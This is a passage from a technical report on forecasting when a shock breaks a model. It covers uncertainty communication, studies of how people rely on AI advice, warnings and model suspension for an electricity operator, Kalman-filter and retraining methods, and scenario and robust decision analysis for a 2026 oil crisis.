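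For almost thirty years from 1996, the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that should contain 90% of outcomes. Ben Bernanke's 2024 review concluded that the charts had "outlived their usefulness" and recommended dropping them because they had weak conceptual foundations, added little that the Bank could not say more directly, and attracted little public attention. The Bank based the width of the bands largely on its past forecast errors, so they were too narrow when a shock was larger than past ones. Inflation in late 2022 was far outside the fan published a year earlier.

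The scenarios that Bernanke recommended usually come without probabilities, which readers need to apply the cost-loss rule. A badly calibrated probability is a poor guide, but without the fan chart those readers have to guess the probability themselves.

### How people treat a model's advice on unfamiliar cases

A warning may be unnecessary if people notice for themselves when cases differ from a model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, with 1,296 online participants in each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. The models' training data included only older defendants, so defendants under about 25 were unfamiliar. In the third task, participants guessed a person's profession from a short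 biography, and the unfamiliar cases were biographies of fewer than 281 characters. The table shows the accuracy of people and models working separately.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

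People who worked with a model did worse than the model alone on familiar cases in every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, but they never beat the model by a statistically significant margin. Much of the narrowing came from the model getting worse.

In the two criminal justice tasks, participants agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar defendants and were less likely to share its mistakes. The same drop in agreement appeared among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so some of it reflects people and models judging young defendants differently, rather than people noticing that the advice had become less reliable. In the profession task, agreement was slightly higher on unfamiliar cases. Letting participants change a case's details and see how the prediction changed made the model seem more useful in the criminal justice tasks, but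 it did not make their decisions more accurate.

The participants were online workers, not judges, and the unfamiliar cases were mixed in with familiar ones. A shock affects every case from some day on. Liu (2026) reanalysed an experiment closer to this situation in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. Players made thirty chess decisions with advice from an AI, and for one group the share of correct advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. The share of good moves these players chose fell from 70% to 21% over the next five decisions, about the same as the accuracy of the advice, and recovered to 33% in the last five. The quality of the moves they chose before seeing the advice barely changed, so the loss came from following the AI. Only 8% of the 48 players whose results allowed the comparison got back to 90% of their earlier level.

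Expertise may partly protect people from wrong advice. In two other datasets in the same paper, wrong advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34% among people judging art and from 51% to 44% among people judging skin conditions, who had an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive evidence that expertise helps. In the art task, the people who resisted wrong advice best also gained least from correct advice, which suggests that they trusted the AI less in general.

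*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same difficulty when people received more detailed advice and explanations. The share of cases in which they rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because they accepted correct advice more often. They showed no detectable improvement in catching wrong advice, and an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A bare "use with caution" message could therefore do harm if it leads people to override a model that is still mostly right.

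### What stated uncertainty does to choices

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed eight doctors mock-ups of a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. One alert told them that the image, which looked like a child's, was unlike the program's training data. Four doctors said they disregarded the program's suggestion because of it. All four non-radiologists wanted such alerts, but only one of the four radiologists did. One radiologist complained that an AI "making an excuse for itself" was a nuisance, and most found a longer version of the alert, with sample training images, unhelpful. In a second study with 33 radiologists, alerts for unusually high or low confidence did not improve accuracy. That study did not test the alert for unfamiliar images, and eight interviews are too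 few to show whether it would help.

Earlier experiments summarised in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggest that general hedging makes people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. People also responded more to the accuracy they had observed than to the AI's stated confidence. In a small study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing the uncertainty of a forecast made participants less confident in their decisions. Their confidence was unrelated to how well they did the task, so the drop was not necessarily harmful.

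Showing a model's uncertainty helps more when it gives people options to choose from. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 people label photographs. Some saw the model's single best guess or its ten best guesses, with confidence figures. Others saw a conformal prediction set, a list of labels that grows when the model is unsure so that it includes the right one about 95% of the time. On familiar photographs, the sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. On photographs blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost, people with the sets were more accurate. The sets' coverage held up fairly well on these images because the lists grew longer. This is a milder test than a lockdown, when a forecast's intervals would miss on the first day. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues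 (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found in a randomised trial that people answered more accurately with such lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage.

The choice of interval can also unintentionally determine the decision. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026), 923 members of the public played a grid operator deciding whether to cut power before high winds could start a fire. A correct decision earned 5 cents, every shut-off cost 2 cents, and leaving the power on when the wind passed 50 mph cost 10 cents. With those payoffs, shutting off the power earns more on average when the chance of such wind exceeds 35%. Adding a forecaster's own confidence rating, in words or through some visual designs, changed people's decisions.

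Earlier studies of the same task found that people were more cautious when they saw a 95% interval than a 50% interval for the same forecast. They seemed to act whenever the interval touched the danger line. The outcome has a 25% chance of exceeding the top of a 50% interval and a 2.5% chance of exceeding the top of a 95% interval, so such readers would act at very different probabilities depending on which interval they saw. If acting is worthwhile once the chance of crossing the line exceeds 4%, a forecaster can use this habit by drawing a 92% interval, which leaves a 4% chance above its upper edge.

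### What a usable warning contains

These experiments suggest that a warning should identify the affected forecasts and what to do about them. The table shows a warning the operator could send to the control room on the second morning of the lockdown in case A.

| Part of the warning | Text for the lockdown |
|---|---|
| What changed | The government closed offices, shops and factories yesterday. Demand was 47.5 GW at 10 °C, and the forecast was 55 GW. |
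| Which outputs are affected | All demand forecasts and their 95% intervals, until further notice. Expect them to be about 7.5 GW too high. |
| What still holds | We assume that each degree below 15 °C still adds 1 GW. We will check this on the first day with a different temperature. |
| What to use instead | Yesterday's demand, plus 1 GW for each degree colder or minus 1 GW for each degree warmer, down to 15 °C. |
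| Who may switch the model off | The shift manager, at any hour and without further approval. The head of forecasting decides when it returns. |

The easiest part of a warning to leave out is what still holds in the model. Without it, people may discard the temperature effect along with the base level and plan badly for the next cold day. The warning should also state what is an assumption, because one day of lockdown data at 10 °C can't show what demand will be at 5 °C. The replacement forecast matters because somebody has to schedule power stations that night. Two of the last six doctors that Radensky and colleagues interviewed did not want to see any suggestion when the program was unreliable, and for them a withdrawn forecast would be clearer than a flagged one.

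Naming one person who can suspend the model prevents a delay in which everybody knows it is wrong but nobody has the authority to act. That person also needs a stopping rule. A simple rule is to suspend the model once its replacement has led to cheaper decisions over an agreed number of days, or immediately if a confirmed event has removed the basis for the forecast. The operator should keep running the suspended model without showing its forecasts to decision-makers, and score it daily, because nobody can tell when it has recovered without a record of its errors. Requiring the model to beat the replacement for two weeks before it returns prevents repeated switching between the two.

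### Guidance for banks and the EU's legal duties

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other US bank regulators, replaced guidance that had applied since 2011. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, banks should monitor whether a model still performs as expected when markets, clients or products change. If it doesn't, they may need to adjust it, rebuild it or add an overlay, which is a manual correction to its output. The guidance also calls for clear roles and accountability throughout a model's life.

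The guidance on urgently needed models is especially relevant in a shock. A bank that needs a model before anyone has validated it should tell the people affected about its limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The guidance doesn't set enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to forecast has to work out its own controls. It doesn't count simple arithmetic as a model either, so it probably exempts a replacement forecast such as "same as yesterday" when the bank relies on it most.

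The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale according to a written plan. Organisations that use such a system will also have to monitor it, and to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties have not started, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it did so mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

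| What the Act requires | Date now in force |
|---|---|
| Commission guidance and a template for monitoring plans | 2 September 2027 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit decisions | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

It is unclear whether a demand forecast counts as high-risk. The Act covers AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply, and the 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component". A system that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically qualify if its failure would not endanger health or safety. A forecast that helps planners save fuel would probably not count, while one that sets the reserve for a −12 °C night is more likely to.

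Systems already on the market when the rules start fall under them only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An organisation that replaces a failed model during a shock in 2028 could therefore take on all the duties that week. It would be wise to prepare the paperwork along with the replacement model.

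## What to use when the model can no longer be trusted

After the shift manager suspends the model, staff still have to schedule power stations for the next day. Their options improve as data from the new conditions accumulate. They can make a crude correction after one day and retrain the model after some months.

### The first days: a fallback and the latest error

The quickest repair is to subtract the model's latest error from its next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. The operator's temperature rule was 7.5 GW too high on the first day of lockdown, so the operator subtracts 7.5 GW from the second day's forecast. If the temperature falls overnight from 10 to 5 °C, the rule gives 60 GW and the corrected forecast is 52.5 GW. Assuming the same demand as yesterday would give 47.5 GW and miss the extra heating. The control room can work out the corrected forecast by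 hand with the replacement rule in the operator's warning, which is yesterday's demand plus 1 GW for each degree colder.

The correction backfires when the shock is brief. If a storm closes businesses for one day, the corrected forecast for the next day is 7.5 GW too low, an error that the uncorrected rule would not have made. Let q be the chance that the drop continues tomorrow and s the share of the error that the operator subtracts. The expected squared error, leaving out ordinary noise, is

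7.5² × [q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²],

which is smallest when s = q. An operator who thinks the closure is 80% likely to continue should therefore subtract 6 GW. The news is usually a better guide to q than the demand figures, since a government order often states when it ends.

Correcting every day also makes forecasts less accurate in calm conditions, because it carries the ordinary noise in each error into the next forecast. Averaging the last few errors reduces the noise but slows the response to a shock.

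| Errors averaged | Typical error on ordinary days | Total miss before the forecast recovers from a 7.5 GW drop |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected rule) | 0.75 GW | grows by 7.5 GW every day |
| Latest 1 | 1.06 GW | 7.5 GW |
| Latest 3 | 0.87 GW | 15 GW |
| Latest 7 | 0.80 GW | 30 GW |

It makes sense to leave the correction off in normal times and switch it on when the error check raises an alarm. The operator should check the data first, since a faulty meter reading would produce a large false correction. Carrying Friday's error over to Saturday also subtracts too much, because a lockdown lowers demand most on working days.

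A fallback that ignores temperature can be less accurate than the failing model it replaces. In the French lockdown study, Obst and colleagues included a standard statistical model that forecasts demand only from past demand. Its average error in the first month of lockdown was 5.4%, against 4.8% for the unadjusted model with temperature and calendar terms.

### The first weeks: models that update quickly

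A Kalman filter is a method that revises a model's numbers after each new observation. It keeps a running estimate of how uncertain each number is and uses that to decide how far to move it. For the base of the operator's rule, the update is

new base = old base − K × (forecast − demand), with K = P/(P + σ²).

P is the variance of the uncertainty about the base and σ² is the variance of ordinary errors. After three calm years P is tiny and K is about 0.001, so a lockdown error of 7.5 GW lowers the estimated base by less than 0.01 GW. If the operator raises P on the first day to allow for a jump of about 7.5 GW in the base, P becomes 100 times σ² and K rises to 0.99. The estimated base then falls by 7.4 GW after one day. From then on the filter averages all the lockdown days, so after ten of them its estimate is accurate to within about 0.24 GW, whereas the latest-error correction stays as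 noisy as on the second day. A false alarm does little harm, because the filter settles back within a week or so.

Obst and colleagues applied this idea to French electricity demand. They froze the shape of each curve in their model and used the filter to adjust only a multiplier on each, leaving about ten numbers to re-estimate. Their second method, fine-tuning, starts from the old coefficients and moves them all in 50 to 100 small steps towards values that fit the lockdown days. The table gives average errors as a percentage of demand.

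| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| With a standard correction for recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Kalman filter, not told of the lockdown | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, told of the lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
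| Changes copied from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard correction helped only a little. It learned from calm years, when errors fade, so it probably treated the lockdown errors as if they would fade too. Giving the filter the date of the lockdown cut its first-month error by a quarter and required no other new data. The researchers placed the break on 16 March, a day before the official start, because demand had already changed. An operator working at the time would probably have set it a day or two later.

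In the first month, even the best combination had twice its usual error. The paper's introduction describes the accuracy as close to its pre-pandemic level, which is fair for the second period but not for that month.

Fine-tuning also showed how demand had changed. The old model had learned that demand rises from Sunday to Monday and drops from Friday to Saturday. During the lockdown all days became like Saturdays, so fine-tuning lowered the weight on the previous day's demand for Mondays and raised it for Saturdays.

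### Borrowing from places hit earlier

Italy locked down on 9 March, a week before France. The French researchers fine-tuned a similar model on Italian data, measured how its coefficients changed, scaled the changes by the ratio of the two countries' demand and added them to the French model. This gave them a lockdown forecast before France locked down. On the first two days of lockdown, the forecast's typical error (root mean squared) was 1,984 MW, against 3,005 MW for the unadjusted model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter that was given information about the lockdown.

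The advantage did not last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and in the second period the copied changes did worse than no adjustment. Borrowed experience is therefore best used as a starting point and soon replaced with local data. It also requires a comparable place that the shock reached first, which did not exist in the Hormuz crisis because the closure hit every oil importer at the same time.

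Treating every day as a Saturday had the largest error of any method in the table, yet adding it to the combination cut the first-month error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It forecast too little demand while the other methods forecast too much, so the errors partly cancelled. For example, if one forecast is 2 GW too high and another is 3 GW too low, weighting them 60% and 40% gives the correct value. The combination set its weights from each method's recent accuracy, so the Saturday method soon lost most of its influence. In the second period, including it made the combination slightly worse.

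New data, such as phone mobility, can also supply information the model lacks, though the two New York lockdown studies differed on whether it helped. Before a shock, mobility mostly follows the calendar, so a model has to learn its separate effect from a few unusual weeks. The operator can run versions with and without the new data side by side and switch only if the version with the new data forecasts more accurately for a week or two.

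### Forecasting by analogy with invented epidemics

Forecasting by analogy means finding past stretches of data that resemble the last few weeks and basing the forecast on what followed them. A new disease has no past data to search, so Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, searched simulated epidemics instead.

1. Simulate many outbreaks with the SIR model, using reproduction numbers (the average number of people one case infects) from about 1.1 to 19. Join several outbreaks to imitate repeated waves, add noise, and cut the results into 18,387 short segments.
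2. Take the latest five weeks of real cases and compare their week-to-week changes with those in the first five weeks of each segment.
3. Keep the 4,422 closest segments, about a quarter of the library.
4. Forecast the median of what those segments did next, up to four weeks ahead.

The researchers chose the numbers of weeks and segments by testing on a second set of simulated outbreaks, without using real disease data. Once about 11 weeks of data exist, the method calculates its prediction intervals from its own recent errors, but before then someone has to choose their width.

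Murph and colleagues ran the method on US state case counts from August 2020 to March 2023, using only the data available on each date. It had a lower average error than 78% of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's models and a better weighted interval score than 76% of them. Most Hub models did worse than a flat-line forecast, so the ten that matched or beat it are a better comparison, and the method outperformed at least half of those. Its 95% intervals contained slightly fewer than 95% of outcomes, but their coverage was much better than that of the Hub's typical intervals.

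The comparison is retrospective, and the researchers knew how accurate the method was on real data while they developed it. They say the comparison does not show that their method is better than the models that teams built during the emergency. The test begins five months into the pandemic. For the spring of 2020, when the method would have been most useful, they show only sample forecasts for four states. The method forecast poorly just before October 2020, when case counts dipped.

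The operator could use the failure operator to build a similar library of one-day closures, slow declines and lasting lockdowns. After one day with an error of 7.5 GW, the closest segments would include both one-day closures and lockdowns, and the median forecast would depend on which kind the operator had simulated more often. The proportions in the library would then act as assumed probabilities for each kind of shock, even if nobody intended that.

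### Retraining: what to do with the shock period

Suppose the operator refits the temperature rule after a 60-day lockdown, using three ordinary years plus those 60 days. The rule's base falls by about 0.4 GW, and the typical error in the records rises from 0.75 to 1.8 GW. The 95% interval widens from 1.5 to 3.6 GW on each side, so the operator would pay for unneeded reserves on every ordinary day.

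Economists faced this problem after the spring of 2020. In *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri (2022) addressed it for vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several economic series from their joint past. They assumed that the relations between the series had stayed the same but that the random disturbances had temporarily become much larger. They estimated from the data how much larger the disturbances were in March, April and May 2020 and how fast the excess faded. A month whose disturbances are s times their usual size then gets a weight of 1/s². With s = 10, the operator's 60 lockdown days count as much as 0.6 ordinary days and shift the base by less than 0.01 GW.

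This gives almost the same estimates of the relations as deleting the lockdown, but different forecasts. Lenza and Primiceri concluded that dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimation but vastly understates uncertainty about the future. If the excess halves every week after reopening, the operator's interval would be about 8 GW on each side after one week and 2.3 GW after four. Deleting the lockdown would give 1.5 GW from the first day of reopening, when nobody knows how fast demand will return.

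Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song (2021) defended the simpler choice of excluding a few months of crisis data from an otherwise unchanged model of the US economy. The model did badly in the second quarter of 2020, but its later forecasts were about as good as the median professional forecast. Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens took a middle position, using a model that estimates which months were one-off outliers and which marked a lasting rise in volatility. Treating the extreme months as missing gave sensible central forecasts but very narrow ranges, which supports Lenza and Primiceri's point about uncertainty.

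All three approaches suit a shock that passes. If people keep working from home after the lockdown, the 60 days are the operator's best evidence, and the old records need the lower weight. The choice depends on whether the old conditions will return, which the operator cannot tell from the data in the first weeks.

Adding a column that is 1 on lockdown days and 0 on other days avoids some of this difficulty. The refitted rule keeps its base of 50 GW, and the column gets a coefficient of −7.5 GW. The lockdown days still help to estimate the temperature effect, and the operator has a first estimate of how much the next lockdown will lower demand. That estimate rests on a single event, though, and the next lockdown might close fewer businesses.

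### Scenarios when no single forecast is defensible

None of these methods can predict when a war will end. When a forecast depends on such an event, some institutions publish several possible outcomes and state the assumptions behind each. In March 2026, less than three weeks after the Strait of Hormuz closed, ECB staff (2026) published a baseline and two scenarios for the euro area. The baseline took energy prices from futures markets on 11 March. For the scenarios, the staff assumed that the war would block a given share of the strait's oil and gas flows, then estimated the resulting prices from past relations between supply and price.

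| | December forecast | March baseline | Adverse scenario | Severe scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz flows lost, April–June 2026 | none | no explicit assumption | 40% | 60% |
| Acute disruption lasts until | – | no explicit assumption | July–September 2026 | October–December 2026 |
| Further damage to energy facilities | – | no explicit assumption | not significant | significant |
| Peak oil price, per barrel | – | $90 | $119 | $145 |
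| Peak gas price, per MWh | – | €50 | €87 | €106 |
| Inflation in 2026 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Inflation in 2027 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Inflation in 2028 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Economic growth in 2026 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The two scenarios differ most in 2027. In the adverse scenario, energy prices fall back quickly, which holds inflation down and pushes it below the baseline in 2028. In the severe scenario, prices stay high and wages rise to catch up. The staff also changed the model. Its usual equations pass little of an energy shock on to other prices, but in 2021 and 2022 a 10% rise in energy prices raised consumer prices by about 1.3%. The adverse scenario uses about a third of that effect and the severe scenario about two thirds.

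The staff did not trust two of their normal methods for this forecast. They left out the usual uncertainty bands because they calculate these from past forecast errors, which would not have reliably shown how uncertain the outlook was. They also used energy prices from three days instead of the usual ten, so that only prices from after the outbreak of war counted. An earlier version, using prices up to 4 March, had put inflation for 2026 at 2.3%, so one week of trading raised the forecast by 0.3 percentage points.

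Brent averaged $103 from April to June, between the baseline and the adverse scenario. But all three price paths peaked in those months, while the actual price dipped in early summer and reached its highest monthly average so far in October. A small set of scenarios can cover the right range of prices and still get the timing wrong, so the scenarios need regular revision. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) raised the baseline for 2026 to 3.0% and added a milder scenario. In September, *Outlook for the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) showed a third set of price paths.

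Language models can speed up this work. Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models for rapid, multi-scenario analysis*, used one to connect 16 existing models of oil, gas, shipping, fertiliser and the wider economy across five Hormuz scenarios, and repeated the analysis weekly for eight weeks. The language model wrote the scenarios, prepared each model's inputs and summarised the results. Every figure came from one of the 16 models, and analysts approved the work at three points. The oil price rose most, by 60.5%, in a long but contained closure, compared with 48.4% in a collapse of the region's energy and water facilities. A company that prepared only for the collapse, because it sounded worse, would therefore underestimate how much its fuel bill could rise.

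Linking models can also create false agreement. In one scenario, four models produced the same 58.3% rise in the oil price because one model's result was used as an input to the others. Sixteen models covered one scenario, but only five covered each of the two most severe. Golden and colleagues report both problems, but they do not compare the results with what happened, so their study shows that the method is fast but does not establish its accuracy.

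### Probabilities inside a scenario

The ECB staff assigned no probabilities to their scenarios. Baumeister, Clark and Huber object in *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026) that scenarios published as single paths do not show how likely extreme outcomes are, which is what policymakers most need to know. They instead fix one part of the future by assumption and calculate a probability distribution for everything else.

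The scenario fixes the path of the world's oil stocks, which fall to the record low of February 1977 by the end of June 2026, stay there for a year and then recover half of the loss in six months. The rest comes from a model of seven monthly series, including the oil price, fuel consumption and drilling. The model combines an ordinary vector autoregression (VAR) with the sum of 250 small decision trees, which let falling stocks have a stronger effect when stocks are already low. The size of the random disturbances also changes over time.

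The researchers simulate the future month by month, thousands of times. In each month they replace the model's figure for stocks with the scenario's figure, and the other series respond in the following months. The share of simulations in which oil costs more than $200 is the probability of a price above $200 under the scenario. This probability rises from 8% to 28% during 2027. The median price stays just below $100 until June 2026 and peaks at $166 in mid-2027, and US inflation peaks near 4.8% in December 2026.

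For October 2026 the scenario implies a price of $140, while the actual price was $125. That $15 error compares well with official forecasts made only weeks earlier, but it is weak evidence for the method. The paper appeared in November, and although its model uses data up to February and one oil price from March, the researchers support their path for stocks with reports from as late as August. The same path also did badly in July, when the scenario has prices climbing from just under $100 but Brent averaged $84. The record low in stocks is another weakness, because the model's only data on stocks at that level come from the 1970s, when the world used far less oil, so the same number of barrels lasted longer.

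The 28% is also conditional on the scenario, which Baumeister and colleagues describe as a low-probability event. To get an overall probability, a reader has to supply the chance of the scenario. Suppose an airline thinks that a shortage of this kind has a 20% chance, and that without one the chance of $200 oil is 1%. Then

0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.4%.

Doubling the first guess to 40% nearly doubles the answer, to 11.8%. The method replaces a hard question about the oil price with a somewhat easier one about oil stocks, which an expert can judge from tanker traffic and storage reports.

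Forecasters can also use market prices. Alongside its March scenarios, the ECB calculated inflation if energy prices followed the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by option prices. Inflation in 2026 would be 4.8%, which is 2.2 percentage points above the baseline. That is higher than in the severe scenario, even though this calculation used the model's ordinary, weaker pass-through. Traders therefore saw a small chance of energy prices worse than those in the staff's severe scenario. Like other probabilities derived from options, the 5% beyond that percentile includes a risk premium.

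### Choices that hold up across scenarios

Some decisions can be made without probabilities. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, analysts test a proposed choice in many scenarios, look for those where it fails badly, and then improve it. They aim for a choice that does acceptably in every scenario, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them.

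Suppose the operator must arrange capacity for January without knowing whether the lockdown will continue. Peak demand could be 63 GW under lockdown, 70 GW in an ordinary winter, or 77 GW if the lockdown ends and the temperature drops to −12 °C. Each GW of capacity above 63 costs €2 million, and each GW of shortage costs €10 million. The table gives total costs in millions of euros. The last column gives each choice's largest regret, which is the most its cost could exceed that of the cheapest choice in the same scenario.

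| Choice | Lockdown continues | Ordinary winter | −12 °C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 GW | 0 | 70 | 140 | 112 |
| 70 GW | 14 | 14 | 84 | 56 |
| 77 GW | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 70 GW, plus factories paid to cut 7 GW if asked | 18 | 18 | 39 | 18 |

Of the first three choices, 77 GW has the smallest regret. Its weakness is the cost of idle power stations in the two milder scenarios. The fourth choice addresses this by paying factories €4 million to be on call and another €21 million if the operator uses them. It is never the cheapest choice, but it costs at most €18 million more than the cheapest.

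The ECB used similar reasoning on 11 June, when it raised its main interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point. According to the ECB's *Monetary policy decisions* (2026), the increase was "robust across a range of scenarios". In the severe scenario published that month, inflation reaches 5.3% in 2027, so higher rates clearly help. In the milder scenario, inflation falls to 1.8% in 2027 and 2028, below the 2% target, and higher rates push it slightly further down. "Robust" therefore means that a small increase does little harm if the milder scenario comes true. The ECB published no rule for weighing the two scenarios, so outsiders cannot check how it did this.

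The main objection to using scenarios without probabilities is that they leave the decision open, or settle it without anyone noticing. If the operator removes the −12 °C scenario from the table, 70 GW has the smallest regret, at €14 million. Whoever chooses the scenarios has then made the decision by treating one event as possible or impossible. Adding scenarios does not solve this, because a sufficiently extreme one can justify almost any precaution.

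A rough probability is often enough to settle the matter. Paying the factories costs €4 million more than the plain 70 GW plan in the first two scenarios and saves €45 million in the third. If p is the chance of −12 °C, the payment is worthwhile on average when

4 × (1 − p) < 45 × p,

which means when p exceeds about 8%. The operator's extreme-value estimates put such a day at no more than once in about 50 years, or 2%. On those figures the factory contract loses about €3 million a year on average, and the operator who signs it is buying insurance. That may still be sensible for an operator who doubts the temperature record or could not survive an €84 million winter.
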